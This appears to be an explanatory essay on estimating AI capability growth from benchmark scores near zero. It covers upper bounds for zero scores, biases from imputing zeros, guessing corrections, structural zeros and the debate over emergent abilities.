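# Measuring AI capability trends when earlier models score zero on the benchmark

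## What a benchmark score measures and where it stops measuring

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. The tasks may be exam questions, programming jobs or mathematical problems. Each model attempts all of them, and its score is usually the percentage it solves. Laboratories release new models every few months, and the most common way to show how fast models are improving is to plot their scores against their release dates.

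A plot of benchmark scores over time becomes uninformative at both ends of the scale. On an old benchmark, nearly every new model scores close to full marks. On a benchmark hard enough to test today's best model, models from a few years earlier often score exactly zero. A row of zeros followed by a high score shows that models improved, but not when they improved or how fast. Estimating the rate of progress from these scores first requires understanding what a score measures.

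### From success rate to score

Most language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. A model's success rate on a task is therefore the probability that it solves the task, and its success rate on a benchmark is the average of that probability over all the tasks. A benchmark score only estimates this average, often from a single attempt per task. A model with a true success rate of 30% on a 100-task benchmark will score about 30, give or take four or five points due to chance.

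The success rate depends on how able the model is and how hard the task is. The standard way to connect them is the logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Here p is the probability of success, and ability and difficulty are numbers on the same scale. When they are equal, p is 50%. As ability rises far above difficulty, p approaches 100%, and as it falls far below, p approaches 0% but never reaches it. A plot of p against ability looks like a stretched letter S.

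The curve comes from item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of test items together. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) apply it to whole benchmarks and give each one its own slope. The curve is steep for a benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard and gentle for one that mixes easy and hard tasks. They chose the S shape as a smooth version of the assumption that scores rise roughly in line with ability, unless the benchmark is much too hard or much too easy. They acknowledge that no single number really captures what a model can do, so the curve is a convenient approximation, though a fairly good one for many benchmarks.

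Solving the formula for ability minus difficulty gives the logit, ln(p/(1−p)), which is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. A success rate of 50% is 0 logits, 90% is about 2.2, and 99% is about 4.6, while 10% is about −2.2 and 1% is about −4.6. Each additional logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7, wherever the model is on the curve. The logit has no finite value at exactly 0% or 100%, so a score of zero gives no finite estimate of ability.

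### Steady progress that looks like a surge

Suppose each generation of models gains 1.5 logits of ability over the last, and eight generations take the same 100-task test. The first generation's ability is 9 logits below the difficulty of the tasks.

| Generation | Ability minus difficulty | Success rate | Expected score, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9.0 | 0.012% | 0 |
| 2 | −7.5 | 0.055% | 0 |
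| 3 | −6.0 | 0.25% | 0 |
| 4 | −4.5 | 1.1% | 1 |
| 5 | −3.0 | 4.7% | 5 |
| 6 | −1.5 | 18% | 18 |
| 7 | 0.0 | 50% | 50 |
| 8 | +1.5 | 82% | 82 |

Progress in this example never speeds up. Between the first and third generations the odds of success grow twentyfold, and the rounded score stays at zero. Between the fifth and eighth they grow by the same factor per generation, and the score goes from 5 to 82. An observer who saw only the last column would probably report a long standstill and then a breakthrough. (Leaps of this shape also feature in the dispute over "emergent" abilities in language models.)

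The slope of the curve at a success rate of p is p(1−p). A gain of one logit therefore raises the score by about 25 points near a 50% success rate, about 5 points near 5%, and about a tenth of a point near 0.1%. That last gain is too small to detect on a test of 100 tasks.

Luck also affects scores. The standard error of a score, meaning its typical random error, is the square root of p(1−p)/n on a test of n tasks. Dividing it by the steepness converts it to logits. With 100 tasks, the error is 0.2 logits at a success rate of 50%, 1 logit at 1%, and 2 logits at 0.25%. A generational gain of 1.5 logits is easy to detect in the middle of the scale, but by the third row of the table it is smaller than the error. The formula is a poor approximation at such low success rates. Even so, this test stops measuring ability somewhere around a 1% success rate.

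### Floor effects and saturation

A floor effect is the loss of information when a test is so hard that models of different ability all score at or near the minimum. Ho and colleagues give the example of GPT and its successor GPT-2, two early OpenAI language models. Both would score 0% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was substantially more capable.

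Saturation is the same loss at the top of the scale. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that by early 2025 leading models scored above 90% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge that had once been a serious challenge. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks and found that 29 showed saturation. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest that seems attainable. If only the first condition holds, they call the benchmark stagnated, and a benchmark on which every model fails belongs in that category.

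In practice, it is hard to tell from statistics alone whether a benchmark is too difficult for current models or already solved. The saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues compares the gap between the first-ranked and fifth-ranked models with the expected noise, and it reaches its maximum of 1 when there is no gap. Five models at 0% would therefore get an index of 1, as would five models at 100%. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that a high index can occur at low scores, where it reflects the limits of current models and the task remains unsolved.

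A benchmark's effective scale can be narrower than 0% to 100%. Guessing on four-option questions earns about 25%, so 25% is the effective zero. Mistakes in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%. Both effects make real score histories harder to interpret.

Scores near the floor also leave the difficulty of the benchmark uncertain, because a model scores close to zero whether the benchmark's difficulty exceeds its ability by 6 logits or by 16. Ho and colleagues estimate difficulty from models' scores, and most scores on the newest benchmarks lie on the flat part of the curve. They think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks as a result.

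### Why new benchmarks start near zero

Benchmark makers deliberately look for tasks on which current models score near zero, because a test that those models half pass may be saturated within a year.

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects. Before a contributor could submit a question, several leading models had to attempt it, and the makers rejected it if the models answered correctly. A multiple-choice question passed only if the models did worse on average than random guessing. The makers logged over 70,000 attempts, and human reviewers chose the final set from the roughly 13,000 questions that passed. ZeroBench, a set of 100 visual puzzles from 2025, went through a similar filter, and the models its makers first tested all scored 0%.

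The filter on Humanity's Last Exam did not reduce scores to zero. GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, and OpenAI's o1 8.0%. Phan and colleagues attribute this to noise. A model that solves a question one time in ten will usually fail it when the makers check, so the question usually stays in, and the model may then get it right in the real test. They warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

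Guessing is another reason to be careful with those numbers. About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice with at least five options, so random guesses on those alone would earn up to 4.8%. Four of the six models that took the full exam in the original paper scored less than that.

Removing questions that current models can solve also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose model A reliably solves 20 of 100 candidate questions and model B reliably solves a different 20. If the benchmark's makers filter with model A only, they discard the 20 questions it solves and keep 80. Model A now scores 0% and model B scores 25%, although both scored 20% on the original pool. Real filters use several models whose abilities overlap, so the effect should be smaller. Still, part of the first rise in scores on a new benchmark may come from newer models failing on different questions than the models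 used for filtering.

The hardest current benchmarks use problems that no human has solved. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a set of 68 open conjectures from the list of problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3% in 2026 and four other AI systems scored 0%. These results can't be used to rank the four systems that scored 0%. According to the paper, scores may also substantially understate mathematical ability, because a model gets no credit for a correct argument that it cannot write in Lean.

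### How quickly models leave the floor

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the top level of FrontierMath, a problem collection run by the research organisation Epoch AI. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote its 50 problems, and Epoch AI keeps 48 of them private for testing. A model earns one point for each correct final answer, with no partial credit. The best score at the benchmark's launch in July 2025 was about 5%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). A few days after the launch, Wolf (2025) reported in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* that OpenAI's o4-mini led with 6.3%, or three of the 48 problems. Most leading models scored 0%.

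The scores in between come from three pages by Epoch AI, which owns the benchmark: *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The last three rows below are from 量子位.

| Model | Version of the test | Score | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-3 | 1 | 0% | none |
| o4-mini | 1 | 6.3% | −2.7 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 1 | 13% | −1.9 |
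| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 19% | −1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1 | 38% | −0.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | 83.0% | +1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 90.2% | +2.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 97.6% | +3.7 |

By September 2026, fourteen months after the benchmark launched, GPT-6 Astra had solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved, and Epoch AI declared the benchmark saturated.

The biggest step in the logit column, from −0.5 to +1.6, falls where the test changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that the June 2026 revision corrected 12 problems in Tier 4 and removed 7, so 19 of the original 50 were faulty. It is unclear how many of those were impossible to get right as written. If, at the extreme, all of them were, GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% would correspond to roughly 60% on the sound problems, or +0.4 logits, and the step would shrink to an ordinary size. Some of the apparent surge therefore probably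 comes from fixing the test. Epoch AI had also raised the limit on how much text a model could process per problem tenfold in November 2025, partway through the series.

Developers' prior access to benchmark problems is a smaller worry than it might seem. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has 28 of the 48 private problems in the first version, with their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the ones Epoch AI held back, the opposite of what one would expect if access had inflated the score.

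Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose in a similar way, but more slowly. o1 scored 8.0% in early 2025, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Fable 5.2 used tools and o1 did not, so the gain reflects both better models and the use of tools.

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose by about 3.5 logits in 22 months, while scores on Tier 4 rose by about 6.4 logits in 14 months, a rate nearly three times as high. But each benchmark has its own slope, as in the formula of Ho and colleagues, so the same gain in ability can move the logit much further on one test than on another. The difference in rates therefore doesn't show that mathematical ability grew that much faster than general academic ability.

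Both histories begin at the first score clearly above zero. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-3 and the models before them have no logit on Tier 4, so the table doesn't show how fast models were approaching their first solved problem. Even people close to the benchmark could not tell. Epoch AI once suggested on its page of sample problems that some Tier 4 problems might resist AI for decades.

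## What a score of zero says about the true success rate

GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 solved none of the 48 private problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, but their true success rates were not necessarily zero. A model that can solve 2% of such problems would still fail all 48 about 38% of the time. A score of zero only puts an upper limit on the success rate, and that limit depends on the number of tasks.

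### The upper bound

Suppose a model has success rate p on a large pool of tasks, and it makes one attempt at each of n tasks drawn at random from that pool. It fails all of them with probability (1−p)^n. With 50 tasks, a model whose success rate is 0.1% scores zero 95% of the time. The probability of a zero falls to 61% at a success rate of 1%, 22% at 3%, and 0.5% at 10%. A zero is therefore good evidence against a success rate of 10%, but almost no help in telling 0.1% from 0.01%.

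The usual convention is to rule out any rate at which a zero would happen less than 5% of the time. Setting (1−p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1−p) is close to −p when p is small, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder for surgeons, credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. A surgeon whose first 50 patients had no complications can conclude that the complication rate is probably below 6%, but not that the operation is safe.

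| Tasks, all failed | 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 2,500 | 0.12% | 0.12% |

Some papers use a two-sided interval, which reserves half of the 5% for errors in the other direction. The upper end is then 1 − 0.025^(1/n), as in *Scoring What Matters* (2026), a paper on comparing language models. For a score of 0 out of 50, the upper end is 7.1% instead of 5.8%.

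The usual standard error fails for a score of zero because its formula uses the observed score as the true success rate, which makes the error zero too. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows this on a real 20-question test of tool use. Bootstrapping, which estimates the error by resampling the results, doesn't help, because every resample of an all-zero set is also all zeros. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either an interval designed for proportions or a Bayesian calculation. The simplest Bayesian version treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely before the test. After a score of 0 out of 50, it gives a 95% probability that the true rate is below 5.7%, with an average of 1.9%.

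That starting assumption is hard to defend for a deliberately difficult benchmark. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* for using existing knowledge, since different "uninformative" starting assumptions can lead to conflicting recommendations when the count is zero. For an AI model, that knowledge might include its predecessor's results or its own scores on easier tests.

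The bound is often too loose to tell models apart. On the 68 conjectures of FrontierMath Erdős, a score of zero is consistent with a true success rate of up to 4.3%, which is higher than the leading model's score of 3%.

### Why repeated runs add less than new tasks

Running the model several times on each task may not tighten the bound as much as running it on more tasks. Six runs on each of 50 tasks make 300 attempts, and 300 failures would give a bound of 1% if the attempts were independent.

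1% is a valid upper bound on the model's average success rate across those 50 tasks, provided that chance affects each run independently. The tasks don't have to be equally hard. For a given average success rate, a score of zero is most likely when all the tasks have the same rate, so differences in difficulty only make the bound more cautious.

Usually, though, people want to know how the model would do on other tasks of the same kind. If the model always solves some tasks in the pool and never solves the rest, the five runs after the first on each task add no information. The bound for new tasks then stays at 5.8% however many times the model repeats the same 50.

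Real results are closer to this extreme than one might expect. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the runs of 26 AI models on 228 software tasks from METR, a research nonprofit. In 83% of model-task pairs, all the runs ended the same way. That share would have been about 60% if the runs had been independent, with success rates that depended only on the model and the length of the task.

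In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a study of small coding agents, one agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each and succeeded in about 19.5% of the attempts. If every task had the same chance of success, the agent would have failed all eight attempts on about 23 tasks, but it did so on 83.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the uncertainty in a score into one part from the choice of questions and another from randomness in the answers. More runs per question reduce only the second part. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both parts on 99 programming problems and found a median intraclass correlation of 0.74, meaning that about three quarters of the variation in outcomes came from differences between problems. The effective sample size is the number of attempts divided by 1 + (R−1)ρ, where R is the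 number of runs per task and ρ is the intraclass correlation. With six runs per task, the divisor is about 4.7, so 300 attempts count as about 64 independent tasks and the upper bound on the true success rate is about 4.6%. This conversion is rough, because the formula describes variance and the correlation may differ on a benchmark where models nearly always fail. Still, the bound is much closer to the 5.8% for 50 independent tasks than to the 1% for 300.

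Tasks can also overlap, for instance when several come from the same source. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, reports an error rate of 0% and a rule-of-three bound of 2.1%, but it does not present that bound as a limit on the real error rate, because the claims checked came in groups from the same cases.

For a single task, repeated runs are the only evidence there is, and a few of them don't prove much. Eight failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 31% on that task. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, points out that a problem a model has never solved may still have a small positive success rate. The data can therefore give a useful minimum for the share of problems that a model is able to solve at all, but no useful maximum. (Researchers can push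 the limit for each task much lower with thousands of attempts.)

### Why a zero breaks a growth rate

If a success rate grows exponentially from p₁ to p₂ over a period t, its doubling time is

t × ln 2 / ln(p₂/p₁)

When p₁ is zero, the formula fails because zero has no logarithm and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. Analysts often work around this by replacing the zero with a small number or adding a constant to every score.

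Suppose the best model solves 0 of 50 tasks one year and 5 of 50 the next. Every line below uses these two scores.

| Treatment of the zero | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Replace it with 5.8%, the upper bound | 15 months |
| Replace it with 1% | 3.6 months |
| Replace it with 0.1% | 1.8 months |
| Add 1 to both scores, in percent | 3.5 months |
| Add 1 to both scores, in tasks solved | 4.6 months |
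| Add 1 to both scores, as fractions | 87 months |

None of these numbers is really a measurement, because a smaller replacement value always gives a shorter doubling time, with no lower limit above zero. The 15 months is not an upper limit either, since the score of 5 out of 50 is also uncertain.

The two scores are fairly good evidence of improvement. If the success rate had stayed the same, each of the five successes would have been equally likely to fall in either year, and all five would have landed in the second year only about 3% of the time. But we can learn very little from the scores about how fast the rate rose, because a rate that doubles only every three years would still produce this pattern about 5% of the time.

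### How different treatments bias the slope

Analysts who drop zero scores usually underestimate growth, because they keep only the lucky results and early models look better than they were. A model with a true success rate of 1% scores zero on a 50-task test 61% of the time, and its nonzero scores average 2.5%. If the true rate rises from 1% to 10% in a year, the doubling time is 3.6 months, but using 2.5% as the starting point gives 6 months.

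Adding a constant makes the result depend on the units, as the last three lines of the table show. Chen and Roth (2022), in *Logs with zeros?*, prove a general version of this for economics, where researchers often take the logarithm of 1 plus someone's earnings. If a policy changes how many people earn nothing, its estimated effect can have any size, depending on whether the data are in cents, dollars or thousands of dollars. They repeated analyses from a leading economics journal that used a similar transformation. In half of the papers, multiplying the outcome by 100 changed the estimate by more than 100%. Adding a constant also flattens growth between low nonzero scores. For example, adding 1 to scores of 1% and 2% turns a doubling into a 50% increase.

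With imputation, the analyst replaces the zero with a chosen value, such as 1% or half the upper bound. Growth will look too fast if that value is below the true rate and too slow if it is above. Choosing the upper bound overstates the old model's ability and so understates the speed of progress, which is not a cautious error for someone worried about fast progress. Winkler and colleagues warn that choices that seem cautious can backfire in this way when the number goes into a further calculation.

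A long run of zeros can also make growth look too slow. Suppose models score zero for several years and then 10%, and an analyst imputes 1% for each zero and fits a straight line to the logarithms of the scores. The estimated doubling time is 3.6 months with one year of zeros, 12 months with three, and 25 months with five. The extra zeros are compatible with fast growth, but imputing the same value for each one lowers the slope of the fitted line.

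Environmental scientists have the same difficulty with pollutants too dilute to measure, for which a laboratory can report only an upper limit. Sköld (2023), in *Trend detection with non-detects in long-term monitoring, a mixed model approach*, compared several ways of treating such results, using data on the pesticide lindane in Swedish herring, where concentrations fell until they were too low to measure. When Sköld extended the series with simulated future years below the limit, the trend estimated from imputed values kept weakening, while a method that treated each limit only as an upper bound settled on a stable estimate. Sköld also simulated data with no trend in which the reporting limit changed halfway. In some cases, imputation found a false trend in every simulated data set.

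The same can happen when a benchmark changes size. Half the upper bound is 2.9% on a 50-task test and 0.5% on a 300-task test. If two equally weak models each scored zero, one on each test, their success rates would appear to differ by a factor of six.

*Administrative Censoring in Ecological Analyses of Autism and a Bayesian Solution* gives two conditions under which dropping or imputing values below a limit may do negligible harm. Few values should lie below the limit, and the limit should be small compared with most of the measurements. Benchmark scores near the floor meet neither condition. Most early scores are zero, and the smallest possible score above zero, 2% on a 50-task test, is large compared with most early models' true success rates.

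An analyst can fit a trend by maximum likelihood without inventing a value to replace the zero. The analyst assumes a curve for how the success rate changes with release date, calculates how probable all the observed counts would be under it, and picks the curve that makes them most probable. A score of zero on n tasks has probability (1−p)^n, where p is the curve's success rate for that model. With 50 tasks, this is 0.995 if p is 0.01%, 0.95 if p is 0.1%, and 0.005 if p is 10%. The zero is therefore strong evidence against a rate of 10% but barely distinguishes 0.1% from 0.01%. Poisson regression, one of the alternatives that Chen and Roth discuss, also needs no replacement value for zeros, and item response models need none for failed tasks. If only the bound is available and not the count, the analyst can use the probability that the true value lies below the bound.

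This approach has the least built-in bias, but it needs at least two scores above zero to give a finite estimate of growth. With only 0 of 50 and 5 of 50, the best-fitting growth rate is infinite, because a first-year success rate of exactly zero fits best. The result also depends on the assumed curve, whose shape can't be checked below the detection limit. Models from the same year also differ for reasons other than luck. Sköld found that ignoring similar variation between years produced misleadingly narrow error bars.

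### Chance level and the correction for guessing

The traditional remedy for lucky guesses on a multiple-choice test is to subtract the successes one would expect from guessing. Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023), in *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, trace the usual formula to Holzinger in 1924. With R right answers, W wrong answers and k options per question, the corrected number of right answers is

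R − W/(k−1)

Corrected for guessing, the score of a model that gets 40 of 100 four-option questions right is 40 − 60/3, or 20. Expressed as a share, the corrected score is (a − c)/(1 − c), where a is the share of correct answers and c is the share expected from guessing alone. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, applies the correction to each question separately because the number of options varies. A model that does worse than guessing gets a negative score.

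The correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly. Kanzow and colleagues note that most people taking exams have partial knowledge, and the same is presumably true of models. A model that can eliminate two of the four options on every question and guesses between the other two would average 50%, which becomes 33% after correction.

Correcting for guessing can greatly change an estimated growth rate. Suppose scores on a four-option test rise from 26% to 31% in a year. The raw scores imply a doubling time of about four years, but the corrected scores are 1.3% and 8%, which imply a doubling time of under five months. The corrected calculation is closer to the growth rate we want to measure, but on a 100-question test each corrected score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the starting value of 1.3% is mostly noise. A chance-level score is also weaker evidence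 of low ability than a true zero. A model that scores exactly 25 out of 100 could know around 10% of the answers, whereas failing 100 open-ended questions gives an upper bound of 3% on the success rate.

Correcting for guessing can also create zeros. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* describes a leaderboard of open models that rescaled scores so that random guessing earned 0. At the time, most models were close to chance on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. In the forum thread *Raw results to normalized results*, the leaderboard's team gave a formula that sets any score below chance to 0. On a 100-question, four-option test, this formula would give about half of all models with no knowledge a 0 and the rest a small positive score, for an average of about 2%. It is better to keep the raw counts and account for guessing in the likelihood,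 by setting the probability of a right answer to c + (1−c) times the success rate without guessing, where c is the probability of guessing correctly.

### Models that cannot take the test

All of these methods assume the model had some chance of succeeding, but sometimes it had none, for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested. For example, a text-only model can't answer questions about pictures, and a model that can't run commands will fail every task that requires them.

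*A comparison of zero-inflated and hurdle models for modeling zero-inflated count data* distinguishes structural zeros, which come from subjects who could not have had the outcome, from sampling zeros, which come from subjects who could have had it but didn't. If a model's zero is structural, the upper bound on its success rate is still correct, but only for the model in that particular setup. It doesn't limit the model's skill at mathematics or programming. A longer test doesn't help, because a text-only model would fail 3,000 picture questions just as surely as 30.

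The test software can produce structural zeros too. On Hugging Face's earlier leaderboard, the software for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, treated a colon as the end of the model's answer. This cut off the answers of models that wrote long explanations, and some of these models scored 0. Several later got decent scores on a much harder set of competition problems.

Statistical methods can estimate the share of structural zeros (scores that could only have been zero) in a large group from the spread of the other counts. When a single model has only zeros, a structural zero and a low success rate explain the result equally well, so someone has to look at what the model did. Including a few very easy tasks in the same format also helps, because a model that fails those too may be unable to take the test.

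When fitting a trend, a sampled zero enters the likelihood as a count, while a structural zero is closer to missing data. The distinction is less clear when researchers fill in a zero without running the test, as METR did for GPT-2 on METR's longer tasks. Such a zero may well be right, but it is a judgement about what the model would have scored, so the upper-bound formula doesn't apply to it.

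## Why scores jump from zero

When a score jumps from zero, the earlier models may have been improving unnoticed, or they may have lacked some ability that a later model acquired. Measuring the old models more carefully on that task can recover the missing part of the trend only in the first case.

### Emergent abilities

The debate over these jumps began with comparisons of models by size rather than release date. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. By this definition, extending the trend from smaller models could not predict an emergent ability. They collected dozens of examples, mostly by plotting scores against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

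On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, the smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute. Scores rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations, which corresponds to a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Google's LaMDA models showed the same pattern, but their scores rose at 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters.

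Another example is Word in Context, a test of whether models understand what a word means in a given sentence. The largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing. Its developers suggested the cause might be the model's architecture or training objective, and proposed trying a different design. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same basic design and several times as much compute, so GPT-3's score was not evidence of a limit to the whole approach.

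### Multiplying the reliability of steps

Many tasks consist of a chain of steps in which one mistake ruins the result. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. It then completes the task with probability p²⁰.

| Reliability per step | Average steps right, of 20 | Tasks solved | Chance of scoring 0 on 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
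| 0.70 | 14 | 0.08% | 96% |
| 0.80 | 16 | 1.2% | 56% |
| 0.90 | 18 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 36% | almost none |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 82% | almost none |

The success rate grows fourteenfold between the first two rows, yet the model would more likely than not score zero on a 50-task test both times. When per-step accuracy rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the model gets only about two more steps right per task, but its score rises from 12% to 82%.

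This effect adds to the one caused by the flat ends of the logistic curve. Raising a step's reliability from 0.70 to 0.80 adds about 0.5 logits to the step and 2.7 to the task. Raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 adds 1.7 logits to the step and only 2.1 to the task. A long task magnifies progress most when scores are lowest. A growth rate based on the first few scores above zero on such a test will greatly overstate how fast the underlying skill is improving.

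### The case that scoring creates the jumps

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) explains many of the reported jumps by the way probabilities multiply across the tokens in an answer, which are words or pieces of words. The usual measure of how well a model predicts text is its loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token. Loss tends to fall smoothly as models grow. If the loss on each token is ℓ, the model gets one token right with probability exp(−ℓ), and a whole answer of L tokens right with roughly that probability raised to the power L. A smooth fall in loss then produces a sudden rise in the share of fully correct answers.

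"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of metric could explain these jumps, using GPT-3 models of different sizes on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When only a fully correct answer counted, scores on four- and five-digit answers jumped as models got larger. The paper then scored the same outputs by how many tokens one would have to add, delete or change to reach the right answer. By this measure, performance improved smoothly with size.

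They also generated more test questions. With enough questions, every GPT-3 model they tried, including the smallest, got more answers fully right than expected by chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as the formula predicts. This second result is more useful to a trend analyst because the original all-or-nothing score still worked. The earlier tests had too few questions to detect the weaker models' success rates.

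The same paper looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests from which many of the claimed examples came. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules. One gives a point only if the answer matches the target exactly, and the other only if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option. This is weaker evidence than the arithmetic experiments, because those two rules are also among the most common ways to score a test. The researchers also produced jumps deliberately. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the images with an error below a chosen cutoff, an ability seemed to appear suddenly.

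Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact matching could disguise gradual improvement. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss was falling even in models whose scores were still near chance. But they considered this explanation incomplete, because multiple-choice tests with no intermediate steps showed jumps too. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that multiple-choice scoring also applies a threshold, and that the LaMDA models' jumps disappeared under a continuous score. They claimed only that the choice of score produced some of the reported jumps, and left open whether models can ever acquire an ability suddenly.

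In practice, the all-or-nothing outcome may be the one that matters. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) make this point about policy in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. A program that almost runs may be useless to its user, and a cyberattack that fails at its last step may do no harm. In such cases, usefulness or danger does jump, even if the underlying skill grew steadily. This objection doesn't refute the scoring explanation, but forecasters still need to predict when full successes will begin, even if they have a smooth curve of partial successes.

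### Jumps that survive a smoother score

The Brier score was the continuous score that smoothed out LaMDA's jumps. For each question, it adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives to the options and the truth, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the rest. Lower is better. With four options, a model that spreads its probability evenly scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25², or 0.75. A model that puts all its probability on one option chosen at random scores 0 when that option is right and 2 when it is wrong, for an average of 1.5. The second model could therefore halve its average Brier score by becoming less confident, without getting better at picking the right option.

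Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found something similar in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On MMLU and C-Eval, a similar Chinese exam, the Brier score improved from early in training. But until the models reached a certain point, it was no better than the 0.75 a model would get by giving each of the four answers equal probability, and the probability on the correct answer stayed at chance. Snell and colleagues also found that a jump remained on MMLU, and on a test of common sense, when they measured the probability of the correct answer.

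Du and colleagues found that models with the same training loss did about equally well on the tests, whatever their size. On eight of the twelve tests, scores improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four (the two exams and two versions of the mathematics test GSM8K), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed. At that loss, a model gives the actual next token a probability of about 11% on average (geometric mean).

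Du and colleagues therefore proposed to define an ability as emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. For a fixed amount of training text, they use the standard relationship between loss and the number of parameters N:

loss = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

Here L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model became, and N₀ and α are constants that researchers fit to data. A threshold in loss implies a threshold in model size, which depends on how much text the model trains on. This is consistent with how Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model could beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute, because it trained on more and better data.

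These thresholds are good evidence that the choice of score doesn't explain everything. But Du and colleagues applied the smoother scores only to the two exams and not to GSM8K, whose problems take several steps, so the flat stretch in GSM8K scores could still come from multiplication. The 2.2 figure isn't universal either, because loss depends on the training text and on how a model divides text into tokens. Past the threshold, scores climbed gradually, so the change would look like a leap only if the next model on the plot were much further along.

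Some evidence for abrupt change comes from measuring a single model many times during training. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning in 34 models. In-context learning is how much better a model predicts text by using what came earlier in the same passage. In every model with more than one layer, the measure rose abruptly after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, from under 0.15 to about 0.4 in units of loss. The measure is continuous, so no scoring threshold could have created the rise. However, the rise comes very early in training. Du and colleagues trained their larger models on up to 3 trillion tokens, and any leading model will have passed this transition long before release.

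### Why multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict

Multiple-choice accuracy can be erratic even when loss is smooth and there is no threshold. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces the calculation from loss to accuracy for five model families and twelve tests. The calculation starts with the log probability that a model assigns to the correct answer, among everything it could write. The next stage converts this to a probability, and the third divides it by the total probability of the listed options, so that the options add up to 100%. The model gets a point if the correct option has the largest share.

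At each stage they calculated how strongly the result on each question correlated with training compute. On a science test called ARC Challenge, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions at the start, but for only 40% after the third stage. The last stage weakened the correlation further.

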